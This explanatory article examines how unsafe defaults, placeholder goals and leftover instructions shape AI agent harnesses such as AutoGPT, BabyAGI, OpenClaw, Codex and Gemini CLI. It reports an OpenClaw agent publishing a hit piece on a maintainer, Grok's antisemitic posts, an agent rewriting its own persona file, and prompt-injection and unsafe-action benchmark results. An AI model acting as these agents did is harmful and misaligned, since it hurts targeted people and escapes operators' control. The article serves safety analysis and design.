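# How unsafe default settings and leftover placeholder goals spread in deployed AI agent systems

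## What is a default in an AI agent system, and what does it mean to fail closed?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that carries out typed commands), a web browser or an email account. The operator is the person or organisation that installs, configures and runs the agent. Before it starts, the agent needs settings for what it should work on, which actions it may take without asking, which accounts it can log in to and when it must stop. Operators choose some of these settings. Others come from a constant in the code, a sample file in a quick-start guide, or a line that a colleague typed months ago for a test, and the agent follows them just as it follows the ones the operator chose.

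### The model and the harness

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agent programs, nearly all of them built for writing software, and describe an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software and configuration around the model: a loop that alternates between asking the model for its next step and carrying that step out, together with the instructions, tools, permissions, memory and limits. Harnesses vary enormously in size. The research baseline mini-SWE-agent has a core of about 100 lines, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs to roughly 1.1 million. Either way, a harness holds some or all of these kinds of setting:

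- The goal and the instructions. Part of this text comes from the operator's request. Part comes from files that the harness finds by itself, such as one named AGENTS.md in the project folder.
- The approval mode, which decides which actions wait for a person's consent. Gemini CLI, a coding agent that Google withdrew from consumers in June 2026 but still updates for enterprise customers, has four modes. They range from read-only planning to "YOLO", which approves everything.
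- The sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. Codex builds one from the isolation features of the operating system. Several other harnesses have none.
- Network exposure. A program that listens on loopback (usually the address 127.0.0.1) accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. A program that listens on all interfaces (often written 0.0.0.0) accepts them over every network the machine has joined, and unless a firewall intervenes that can include the public internet.
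- Credentials: the keys and passwords with which the agent logs in elsewhere, and also the ones that other people or programs must present before the agent will obey them.
- Limits on steps, time and money. In mini-SWE-agent these are almost the whole safety system.

Harnesses can also use tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that eight of the eleven harnesses support. Each server runs as a separate process with its own settings, so an agent with three MCP servers has four sets of defaults, including the harness's own. The line that starts a server can also contain a hidden default. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) describes declarations that name a server package but no version. The package manager then selects the version, so the same line can start different code on different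 days.

### Defaults, placeholders, leftovers and mistakes

A default is the value a system uses when the operator has set none. OpenAI's *Config basics* tells Codex users to leave out a feature's key if they want its default, and by default the shell tool is on and the memory feature is off. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code creates no settings file on installation, so an operator looking for the configuration may find an empty folder while every built-in value is in force. Developers choose some defaults carefully, knowing that many people will never change them. Others exist because a programmer needed a value to get a test to run, and the two kinds look alike in the code.

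Placeholders are example values that the operator should replace before use. Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* includes one in the expression `${MY_API_TOKEN:-default-token}`, which shows how a settings file can use an environment variable (a named value that a program receives when it starts). The program uses the variable if it exists and the literal text "default-token" if it does not. The expression is harmless as an example of syntax, but if an operator pastes it unchanged into a real settings file, the program will use a string from public documentation whenever the variable is missing.

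A whole file can act as a placeholder. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* covers most of the keys that Codex reads, and OpenAI asks readers to copy only the ones they need. Someone who copies all of it turns the example values into explicit settings. If OpenAI later tightens a default, the old value in the copied file will still override it.

A leftover value is one that somebody chose for another task or at an earlier time and that still applies. A Claude Code user can create one with a single keystroke by answering a permission prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again". The program then writes a standing approval to a local settings file, where it remains after the task ends.

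A leftover goal is a goal or instruction still in force that the current operator did not choose or no longer intends. AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, had default goals for users who typed none, so a run on those goals fits this definition from the start. More often, someone will have written the text for a purpose. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, searches Claude Code's folders for skills (packages of reusable instructions), so skills installed for Claude Code also take effect in OpenCode. OpenHands, another open-source harness, prompts the model to record lasting facts in AGENTS.md and also loads instructions from that file, so text written by the model rather than a person can steer a later session.

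An operator's mistake differs from a default because the operator made a choice but got it wrong. For example, an operator might type a limit of 1,000 dollars when they meant 100. An operator might also misspell the name of a setting, so the program ignores that line and keeps the default, even though the operator appears to have changed it.

You often can't tell from a configuration file alone whether someone chose a setting deliberately. The line `approval_policy = "never"`, which stops Codex from asking for consent, looks the same whether a security team debated it or someone pasted it from a forum. Kapner and colleagues, who scanned configuration files in 3,171 public code repositories, rightly do not assume that a broad permission is an accident. For the same reason, a count of risky lines can include deliberate choices.

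### How the values combine

The effective configuration is the set of values a program uses at run time, after it has combined defaults, files, environment variables and overrides. Programs usually apply these from general to specific. The program starts with the fallback in its code, replaces it with a value from a settings file if there is one, then with an environment variable, and finally with a command-line flag, an option typed into the command that starts the program. Google documents this order for Gemini CLI, which has seven layers because it reads four kinds of settings file. The order is older than agents and not unique to them. Salesforce's *CLI Parameter Resolution Order* describes much the same ranking for an ordinary command-line tool.

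Scout, an agent invented for this example, does market research with a web browser, a company email account and a payment card. Other programs can send Scout commands over the network if they present a token, which works as a password. The operator installs Scout, copies the sample settings file as the quick-start guide suggests, and starts it with no command-line options. Nobody has chosen a goal, a token or a spending limit.

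| Setting | Fallback in code | Copied sample file | Environment variable | Flag | Effective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | none | "Email ten garden-furniture shops and ask for prices" | not set | not set | the garden-furniture goal |
| Token | none | `${SCOUT_TOKEN:-change-me}` | not set | not set | "change-me" |
| Spending limit | −1 (unlimited) | absent | not set | not set | unlimited |

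Scout starts without an error and gets to work. Its goal and token are placeholders from the sample file, and its spending limit is a default from the code. If Scout listens on loopback, only programs on the same machine can try the token. If it listens on all interfaces, anyone who can reach the machine and has read the quick-start guide can give orders to an agent with a payment card and no spending cap. No single row of the table shows this danger, because it comes from the combination of these settings with a network setting that the table leaves out.

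The code that does the combining can go wrong as well. Suppose Scout's programmer wrote this line in Python:

```python
limit = flag_limit or env_limit or file_limit or -1
```

Python's `or` skips any value that counts as false, including zero. An operator who sets the limit to 0 in the settings file to prevent spending therefore gets −1, which removes the limit. The programmer should have tested whether the value was missing. Real systems also use unlimited defaults. For example, Gemini CLI's cap on turns per session defaults to −1, which Google documents as unlimited, although a separate check for endless loops is on by default.

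Real products use more complicated rules than this simple order. Codex ignores a project's own settings files unless the user has marked the project as trusted, and an organisation can forbid particular values, such as a setting that tells Codex never to ask for approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ranks settings managed by the organisation above even the command line. It also combines permission rules from different files, whereas for other settings one file overrides another. Deleting a permission from one file therefore does nothing if another file also grants it. When the combined rules conflict, Anthropic gives the order as deny, then ask, then allow, so a broad denial overrides a narrow permission. Google lets users turn on Gemini CLI's YOLO mode only from the command line, which prevents it from being left on in a settings file, though a script that starts the program could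 still turn it on.

A default can also change when the operator changes a different setting. Codex normally answers web searches from a stored index, partly to reduce the agent's exposure to hostile text on live pages. If the operator gives Codex full access to the machine, the search default also switches to live results, so one change makes both settings riskier.

The meaning of a line in a file depends on the program that reads it. Kapner and colleagues separate three kinds of evidence: that a declaration exists in a file, that a particular product documents a particular meaning for it, and that an actual deployment uses it. Their scan measured the existence of declarations, and they checked meanings against documentation, but they did not measure deployments. They had at first classed blanket permission for `find`, a file-search command, as permission to run anything, because `find` can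 launch other programs. Claude Code's documentation excludes that use from blanket approval, and correcting the error removed 62 findings. The program they had written to check the scanner contained the same error.

### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails closed if it refuses or stops when a setting, a check or an answer is missing, and fails open if it goes ahead anyway. Nobody set a spending limit for Scout, and it fails open by spending without one. A fail-closed Scout would treat the missing limit as zero, or refuse to start until someone set one.

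Failing closed is harder for the goal and the token. A rule that stops Scout when they are missing would not help here, because the sample file filled them in. To fail closed against a placeholder, a program has to recognise the sample value and treat the field as blank. Leftover values are even harder to detect, because nothing in the value marks it as a leftover.

Agent products fail closed in some cases and open in others. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a command that matches no permission rule waits for a person's approval, which Anthropic calls "fail-closed matching". But Anthropic also notes that in most unattended runs, Claude Code skips the check that asks whether the user trusts the current folder. Inside the project folder, OpenCode allows most actions that no rule covers, but in unattended runs it rejects every action that would have needed a person's answer. It therefore makes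 more sense to apply "fail-closed" to a particular check, and to specify whether a rule or a person is missing, than to apply it to a whole product.

A check can also fail before it finishes. Codex can send a proposed action to a second model session for review, and Barbaste and colleagues report that Codex fails closed if the review times out or comes back garbled. OpenHands can use the worst of several analysers' risk ratings, and it counts a crashed analyser as a rating of "high".

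The principle behind failing closed is "fail-safe defaults", one of eight design principles for systems that many people share, which the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The list grew out of five principles that Saltzer had drawn a year earlier from work on Multics, an early multi-user system, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012). Saltzer and Schroeder credit fail-safe defaults to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser and state the principle as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A system that follows it denies access by default and identifies the conditions for granting it. They warn against designs that allow access by default and try to list the cases to refuse.

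They give two reasons. First, the designers of any large system will fail to think properly about some of the objects in it, and for those objects it is safer to refuse access by accident than to grant it. Second, errors in a mechanism that grants permission are found sooner than errors in one that excludes people. An error in the first kind tends to refuse access to somebody who needs it, and that person quickly complains. An error in the second kind tends to let someone in, which can go unnoticed through years of normal use because ordinary users don't check whether they can reach things that should be off limits.

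The same asymmetry applies to Scout. If a missing limit meant zero, the operator would get an error message when Scout first tried to buy something. When a missing limit means unlimited, the agent appears to work, and the operator may not notice a problem until the card statement arrives. Governments' current "secure by default" guidance for software makers rests on the same idea.

Complete mediation, another of the eight principles, applies to leftovers. It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save effort by remembering the result of an earlier check, and they insisted that the system update remembered results whenever someone's authority changes. Choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" creates a remembered result of this kind.

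Saltzer and Schroeder wrote their 1975 rule for access to stored information, and a goal is not a permission, so the rule needs some care when applied to agents. Their argument about noticing mistakes does carry over, because an agent that stops for lack of a goal is more conspicuous than one that is pursuing a sample goal and appears to work normally. But a refusal can also go unnoticed. If an agent declines to act at three in the morning, nobody may find out until a report fails to arrive, and if its job was to renew a certificate or send an alarm, the refusal itself does harm. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They took a violation as a reason to review that part of the design until someone had either accounted for the trouble or shown it to be unimportant.

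## What does an agent do when nobody fills in its goal?

When an operator leaves the goal blank, a harness can stop and prompt for one, insert a goal from its own code, or start the model with no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, started six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google with no task, three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model's closing message in one cycle became its input in the next. The models could store notes and send messages to the operator, but could not act on anything else.

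No model sat idle in any of the 18 runs. In seven runs, including all three each of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the model gave itself a project and worked through it. In one run, o3 started with the behaviour of ant colonies, then designed an algorithm modelled on ants' scent trails, and finally found four bugs in a program it had no means of running. In the other eleven runs, the models either designed experiments on their own behaviour or wrote philosophy about their own nature. The two models that always invented projects sent the operator few messages, with o3 averaging fewer than one per run and GPT-5 averaging 2.3, compared with 8.3 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

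Szeider's prompt, however, pushed the model to act. It described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose something to explore, so doing nothing would have violated the instructions. Szeider also set the randomness of the models' output at or near zero, which makes repeated runs more alike and three matching results weaker evidence. The experiment shows how these 2025 models responded when invited to do anything. A blank field in a real product might have a different effect, and in the best-known case the model never received a blank field, because the harness had already filled it in.

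### Pressing Enter in AutoGPT

AutoGPT became popular in the spring of 2023. At the start of a run, AutoGPT's setup code prompted the user for a name, a role and up to five goals, with the notice "Entering nothing will load defaults." Three presses of Enter were enough to get through it:

1. At the prompt for a name, an empty answer became "Entrepreneur-GPT".
2. At the prompt for a role, an empty answer became a description of an AI that develops and runs businesses autonomously.
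3. At the prompt for the first goal, an empty answer ended the questions. Because the list of goals was still empty, the program filled it with "Increase net worth", "Grow Twitter Account" and "Develop and manage multiple businesses autonomously".

AutoGPT's developers printed this default text beside each prompt as an example of what to type. That was more open than a hidden fallback, since a user who read the screen knew roughly what pressing Enter would do. But a user who pressed Enter just to see the program work also gave it an ongoing goal of making money.

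Each of the three fields also fell back to its own default separately, and the setup code did not compare the goals with the role. A user might have typed "RecipeBot" as the name and "an AI that plans family dinners" as the role, then pressed Enter at the first goal, expecting the program to work out the goals from the role. RecipeBot would then have started work on increasing net worth and growing a Twitter account.

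The default role had a bug as well. The code looked like this, with the sentence shortened:

```python
if ai_role == "":
    ai_role = "an AI designed to ... run businesses with the"
    " sole goal of increasing your net worth."
```

Python joins neighbouring pieces of quoted text only if they belong to the same statement, and a statement can run over several lines if it is inside brackets. Here the text is split over two lines without brackets, so Python stores a role that ends at "with the". It then reads the second line as a separate statement that does nothing, and discards the text. This is valid Python, so the programmer sees no error. A few lines earlier, the same sentence appears inside the brackets of a function call, where Python joins the halves correctly. The user therefore saw the whole sentence as an example, while the model received only the first half.

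In *AutoGPT's Prompt*, the blogger bricetebbs published the text that AutoGPT sent to the model on 18 April 2023. The role breaks off at this point, after "run businesses with the", and the next line starts a different instruction. bricetebbs didn't record which version of the program produced the prompt, so the missing brackets are only the likely explanation. The same prompt contains "withoutseeking", which is what Python produces when it does join two pieces of text but the programmer forgot to include a space.

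The missing half of the sentence stated the agent's purpose. Losing it made little difference for someone who accepted all the defaults, since "Increase net worth" was also the first goal on the list. The full sentence would also have changed meaning in the prompt. On the setup screen, "your net worth" meant the user's, but after "You are Entrepreneur-GPT" it would have meant the agent's.

Users could not change other parts of the prompt during setup. These included an instruction to make decisions independently, without seeking user assistance, and a list of constraints that repeated "No user assistance". The prompt also listed nineteen commands, including ones to search the web, delete files, start further agents and run shell commands. It had no command for Twitter and named no Twitter account, so the agent had a goal but no obvious way to reach it. The only limit on how to make money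 was a request for "simple strategies with no legal complications".

AutoGPT's prompt told the model to work without a person's help, but in its normal mode AutoGPT waited for the user to approve each command. The user could turn these approvals off, leaving only the prompt and the limits of the machine to restrain the agent.

Hugging Face, a site where people share models and small applications, hosts copies of the setup file that still contain the default goals and the split sentence. At least one copy belongs to an application that the site lists as "Sleeping", so finding the file there doesn't show that anyone is running the application.

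### World hunger as a sample objective

BabyAGI, another open-source agent from 2023, worked through a list of tasks. It carried out the first task, stored the result, asked the model for new tasks to serve the overall objective, reordered the list and started again. Users made a settings file by copying a sample included with the program. Kanaries' *Introducing Babyagi*, a third-party guide, shows a version of this file with the objective "Solve world hunger".

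The same file contains a placeholder for the OpenAI key, `your_openai_api_key`. If the user doesn't replace it, OpenAI rejects it and the agent can't run. Nothing rejects an unedited objective, because "Solve world hunger" is a valid one. So the user has to edit the file, but only the lines that would otherwise cause an error. BabyAGI's setup steps likewise required the keys but made setting an objective optional.

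Guides for new users did mention the objective. IBM's *What is BabyAGI?* tells readers to set it by changing the value in the copied file. The *BabyAGI tutorial* on lablab.ai gives the same advice to anyone with their own task. Its example replacement is "Python function that adds two numbers", which a hurried reader could just as easily paste in. Both guides rely on readers to change the objective, and the program doesn't check whether they have.

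A placeholder can also become a default. *claude's babyagi implementation* (martinbowling, 2024), a rewrite of the program, hard-codes the goal "Solve world hunger" and a first task of developing a comprehensive plan to solve it. Anyone who runs the script unedited gets that goal without copying a sample file.

World hunger is a fairly good placeholder because a user who wanted a market report and got an essay on grain distribution would immediately realise that something was wrong. "Increase net worth" is riskier because it's plausible, and many people would read the agent's first few steps and think it was following their instructions. But even an absurd goal costs money while the agent runs, since each pass through BabyAGI's loop sends more requests to a paid model.

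### A persona file that the agent may rewrite

Text can steer an agent without looking like a goal. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run themselves and connect to their messages, files and calendars. It reads a description of its character from a file named SOUL.md, and its developers supply a starting version. That version, the *SOUL.md template*, tells the agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking questions. It ends: "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it."

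OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* explains that the program inserts the file into the prompt in normal sessions, "so it has real weight". An agent that accepts the invitation to edit it therefore writes its own standing instructions. The template tells the agent to inform the user of any change, but that rule is in the same file, so the agent could edit it too. The file affects the agent as a configuration file would, although an unofficial handbook, ClawDocs' *SOUL.md Guide*, says "A soul is not a configuration file".

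OpenClaw has also revised its template's instructions on acting in public. An older version told the agent to be careful with emails, tweets and anything public, and added, "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." The current one reads, "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." The older rule depended on the agent having doubts, so a model that was confident and wrong would not ask. The current rule depends on whether somebody requested the action, which is easier to check against a record of the conversation. But a broad request can still cover many actions that the person never imagined.

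### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. According to Longterm Wiki, the agent submitted a code change to matplotlib on 10 February, with tests showing a 36% speed-up. Shambaugh closed the submission because it addressed a task the maintainers had reserved for human newcomers. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words intended to damage his reputation. Shambaugh documented what followed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog. The series includes the operator's account and the agent's SOUL.md.

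The operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month and called the project a social experiment. By the operator's account, the agent's main job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had told it to schedule its own reminders, blog frequently and handle replies alone, in messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before it was published. When the agent reported that people were angry, the operator answered, "you should act more professional", and left it running for six days after the post. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also quotes a conditional apology for any personal harm to Shambaugh.

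As a precaution, the operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine and gave it its own accounts, which kept it away from the operator's personal data. But the agent could still publish to the open internet under its own name, so the isolation did not protect Shambaugh.

Rathbun's SOUL.md still had the outline of OpenClaw's template, but somebody, or the agent itself, had changed much of the wording. Some of the new wording may have come from OpenClaw's personality guide, which includes a prompt that users can paste into their agent to make it rewrite its own SOUL.md. Six of the prompt's eight instructions appear almost word for word in Rathbun's file.

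| OpenClaw's template | Rathbun's file | Where the change may have come from |
|---|---|---|
| "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | Probably a person, given the spelling |
| "Have opinions." | "Have strong opinions", with an order to stop hedging | Close to the ready-made prompt |
| Advice to take care with public actions | Missing | Possibly the prompt's order to delete rules that sound "corporate" |
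| A list of boundaries | One rule against being an "asshole" and leaking private material, then "Everything else is fair game." | Unknown |
| No equivalent | "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" | Unknown; the operator could not date them |
| Invitation to edit the file | Unchanged | The template |

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted autonomously, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had only pretended to be an agent. These are the judgements of one person, who was also the target, but Shambaugh set out the evidence for each. An activity record in The Shamblog shows the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. The research and writing were also done too quickly for a person working by hand. This is strong evidence against a human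 impostor, but much weaker evidence against an operator who typed one sentence telling the agent to retaliate, and Shambaugh acknowledges that the operator could have sent messages throughout.

There is some reason to take the 20% seriously. Li (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Rathbun had also used. OpenClaw agents left alone post at regular intervals, and human prompting disrupts that rhythm. Using this and other signals, Li concluded that humans overwhelmingly drove the site's most famous episodes, in which agents seemed to found religions and declare hostility to humanity. Rathbun would be difficult to analyze in a similar way, because much of its activity on GitHub, the code-sharing site where this took place, came in response to other people.

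Within the 75%, Shambaugh considers two ways the file could have become so combative. The operator may have written it more or less as published. Several lines have human spelling mistakes, and an operator has an obvious motive to play down their own part. Or the agent may have changed the file step by step, as the template encouraged, while absorbing material from places such as Moltbook. Many lines read like a model's prose, and the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some lines and the agent others.

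OpenClaw's ready-made prompt would fit that middle position well. If the operator pasted it in, a person started the rewrite, the model carried it out, and OpenClaw supplied many of the words. The result would mix human and machine prose, and the agent might have deleted the template's cautions because the prompt instructs it to remove anything that could appear in an employee handbook. But the guide is undated, so OpenClaw may have published it after the incident. The prompt also doesn't contain "Don't stand down" or "Champion Free Speech", which are among the lines that best match what the agent did.

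Someone or something had heavily altered Rathbun's file from the default, and the operator had also given the agent a real goal. The case therefore can't show how an agent with the original SOUL.md would have reacted to the same rejection. It is evidence about inherited wording, a template that invites an agent to edit its own instructions, and an operator who didn't know what was in the file. OpenClaw's current line about public actions might not have prevented the post, because the operator had asked for frequent blogging and the agent could have treated an angry post as part of that request.

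### Old instructions return in Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that runs before anything reaches the model. The update added retired instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours.

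xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes, to find out which lines had caused the problem. The company blamed three instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others were to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". By xAI's account, these led Grok to match whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

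The lines about tone and engagement became dangerous when combined with the line about giving offence, on a site where strangers could choose the thread. On their own, they would look harmless in a review, since a company might well want a chatbot to match the tone of a conversation.

A Dutch web page, *groks instructies*, reproduces xAI's whole statement. xAI says it usually tests the model first, then again with its prompt and tools. It does not explain how the July update got past these checks. It says the model was not at fault and other services using Grok were unaffected, which fits a problem in the code around one bot. xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the system and promised more monitoring.

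Two months earlier, in May, Grok had started mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts and stop employees from changing them without review. In July, the text came through a code change. A reviewer who reads only the prompt file will not see lines that another program adds to the prompt later.

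Czopek's article also reports that xAI deliberately changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, days before the failure, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". In its statement, xAI blamed the revived text and did not mention this edit, even though both would push Grok toward similar behavior. xAI ran the ablations itself and did not publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how much each set of instructions contributed. The claim that old text returned to the prompt is specific and plausible, though it rests only on the company's account, and it is much less certain that this text was the whole cause.

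### Three kinds of leftover goal

These cases involve three different routes to a leftover goal.

| Kind | Clearest case | Who wrote the text | Why the operator may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal never set | AutoGPT | The developers, as a fallback | The program starts normally |
| Example kept | BabyAGI | The developers, as an illustration | The settings file looks complete |
| Old instruction revived | Grok | The operator, for an earlier version | The text may not be in the file that people review |

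These cases call for different remedies. A program can detect that a goal was never set, because the field is empty when the fallback applies, and its developers can then decide whether the program should stop. To detect a kept example, the program has to recognise the sample text, as Scout would have to with its garden-furniture goal. To find a revived instruction, someone has to look at the full prompt that reaches the model. Rathbun's SOUL.md doesn't fit neatly in any row, because it began as an example and by February contained lines that nobody could trace to a decision.

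Evidence of harm is uneven across the three. Grok's posts did real harm in public and came at least partly from a revived instruction. Rathbun's attack did real harm to one person, and the file behind it had been heavily edited. There appears to be no well-documented case of serious harm from a goal that nobody had touched. Accounts from early users suggest that this is partly because AutoGPT struggled to finish large tasks. On its discussion board, one user described trying several ways to earn revenue with the program, including an automated trading script. The program gathered information and tested its trading rules but always crashed before it finished, and the user's larger projects ended in bugs or endless loops. Someone who pressed Enter three times to accept the default goals was probably no more successful.

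The failures of 2023 are weak evidence about what would happen now, because agents are far more capable and could do much more with the same three goals. AutoGPT's settings also don't show how many people ran it on the default goals, because the setup code passed on a name, a role and a list of goals without recording whether the user had typed them.

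## Which permissive settings do agent products ship with?

Some newer agents ask for approval much less often than AutoGPT did. In April 2026, OpenClaw stopped asking before it runs commands on the operator's own machine. In August, for many customers, Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automatic check. Gemini CLI still asks about each tool call unless the user picks another mode. Docker documents a similar default for Docker Agent, a tool for building and running agents, except that read-only tools run without approval.

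The table below compares these four products with Codex. Most of the sandbox and limit entries come from Barbaste and colleagues, who recorded the version of each program they read. They had only March 2026 source code for Claude Code, so those entries may be out of date. OpenClaw (2026) announced its no-prompt default in the release notes for version 2026.4.2, and OpenClaw's *Security* (undated) covers its network settings. The dates for Claude Code's new default come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The information on Gemini CLI's safety checker comes from a code analysis in *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026).

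| Setting | OpenClaw | Gemini CLI 0.50.0 (July 2026) | Claude Code | Codex 0.144.1 (July 2026) | Docker Agent (undated documentation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval mode | No prompts for commands on the host (2026.4.2, April 2026) | Prompt for each tool call | Automatic check on Pro, Max and Team plans (from 14 August 2026) | Rules allow, prompt or forbid | Prompt for everything except read-only tools |
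| Sandbox | None (2026.6.11, July 2026); optional Docker sandbox (undated documentation) | Built in | Opt-in (March 2026) | Built in | Separate sandbox mode |
| Network exposure | Loopback; wider in container images (undated documentation) | Local terminal program | Local terminal program | Local terminal program | — |
| Authentication | Login for the server, pairing code for unknown senders (undated documentation) | Login to the computer | Login to the computer | Login to the computer | — |
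| Step and spending limits | Limit on the rate of requests (2026.6.11, July 2026) | 100 turns in the code; unlimited in Google's documentation | Runs until the model ends its turn (March 2026) | Runs until the model ends its turn | — |
| If a check is unavailable | No check by default | Model-based checker allows the action (spring 2026) | Background sub-agents treat an unanswerable prompt as a refusal (March 2026) | Reviewer's failure counts as a refusal | — |

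A dash marks an unconfirmed value, and "built in" means that the program includes a sandbox, though sessions may start outside it. The rows on network exposure and authentication matter most for OpenClaw because it runs as a server, called the gateway, that chat apps and other devices connect to. The coding agents normally take instructions from the person at the keyboard.

None of the five products has a confirmed default cap on spending, and their step limits are unclear. According to Google's documentation, Gemini CLI allows unlimited turns per session, but Barbaste and colleagues found a limit of 100 turns in the code. One figure may apply to the whole session and the other to a single request. Gemini CLI also stops after five identical tool calls, and after thirty turns on one request, a model periodically checks whether the agent is stuck.

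Step limits vary widely among other harnesses. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, allows about 90 steps per request. OpenCode has no step limit, but after three identical calls in a row, it asks the user what to do. Pi, a minimal agent, has neither a step limit nor a check for repeated calls, which its developers document as a design choice.

### Gemini CLI's four approval modes

Suppose a developer asks Gemini CLI to fix a failing test. What the agent can do next depends on the mode:

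- In PLAN mode it can read files but not change the code. It presents a plan, and the developer has to approve before it can leave the mode.
- In DEFAULT mode it asks before it edits the file and again before it runs the test. The developer can approve once, approve always or refuse.
- In AUTO_EDIT mode it edits the file without asking, but still asks before it runs the test.
- In YOLO mode it does both without asking. Barbaste and colleagues describe this mode as intended only for automated and scripted runs.

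AUTO_EDIT gives less protection than it may seem to. If the agent rewrites the test file and the developer then approves the test command, that approval also covers any code the agent just added to the file.

Products also differ in what "approve everything" means. Li and colleagues report that Gemini CLI implements its YOLO mode as a rule with priority 998, which overrides nearly all the others. Anthropic says that an operator's deny rules still apply in bypassPermissions, Claude Code's closest equivalent. Deny rules also apply in Docker Agent's autonomous mode. Hermes blocks twelve kinds of command, including wiping a disk, even in its YOLO mode. It reads the YOLO setting only at start-up, so a hostile skill can't switch it on later. An operator who is used to running Claude Code with prompts off and relying on a few deny rules could lose that protection by doing the same in Gemini CLI.

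### Letting a model approve the actions

Claude Code used to require the user's approval before every file write and shell command. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic called that default "purposefully conservative" and offered auto mode as an alternative for long tasks. Auto mode is now the default on the plans listed in the table. In this mode, a separate classifier model reviews every tool call and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to requiring the user's approval.

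The default permission mode depends on the account as well as the program. In August, auto mode was still opt-in for Enterprise customers and for people using Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, although Anthropic planned to extend the default to them. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a terminal session starts in Manual mode when nothing else selects a mode.

Auto mode ignores existing permission rules that are broad enough to allow any code to run, such as a blanket approval for Python commands, because they would let the agent skip the classifier. But the rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, which can take one press of Shift+Tab, even if somebody approved them months ago.

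Fewer approval prompts don't necessarily make an agent less safe, since people approve most of them anyway. A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much protection an automatic reviewer adds. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read, and ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex 0.144.5, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded in Full Access mode, compared with 5.83% when Codex's automatic reviewer was on.

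No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% even with Claude Code's permission checks bypassed, so there is little to learn from those runs about what auto mode adds. The Codex comparison is more useful because the model stays the same. It is weaker evidence about the whole product, since Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection rather than OpenAI's, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

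The defaults of agent-building frameworks carry over into whatever developers build with them. Docker Agent has cautious defaults, but a user can press A at any approval prompt to put the session into autonomous mode. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets a developer write a function that decides whether each tool call may go ahead. Anthropic warns that in some modes, including bypassPermissions, the toolkit can approve a call before that function runs. A developer might write a careful check, copy one of these modes from an example, and never find out that the riskiest calls bypass the check. A stricter mode, dontAsk, denies those calls instead.

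### When Gemini CLI's safety checker isn't working

Gemini CLI has a model-based safety checker called Conseca. Li and colleagues found that it returns "allow" when it is disabled, hasn't initialised, or has no policy to apply. A disabled checker has to let actions through, but the other two cases are a problem because the operator may believe the checker is protecting them.

Li and colleagues conclude that any failure to initialise leaves the agent's tools unrestricted. That seems right for YOLO mode. In DEFAULT mode, if Barbaste and colleagues are correct, the user would still get a prompt for each tool call as another layer of protection. But nobody is there to answer prompts during an unattended run, and people who run agents unattended are also the most likely to use YOLO mode.

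In ClawsBench, Li and colleagues gave agents 44 tasks in working imitations of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. In 24 of these tasks, an agent could do something harmful, such as forwarding confidential data or deleting protected emails. In a pilot with a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agents took unsafe actions in 48% of safety trials on Gemini CLI and 18% on OpenClaw, though they completed a similar share of ordinary tasks on both. The agents had instructions for using the services but no extra safety prompt.

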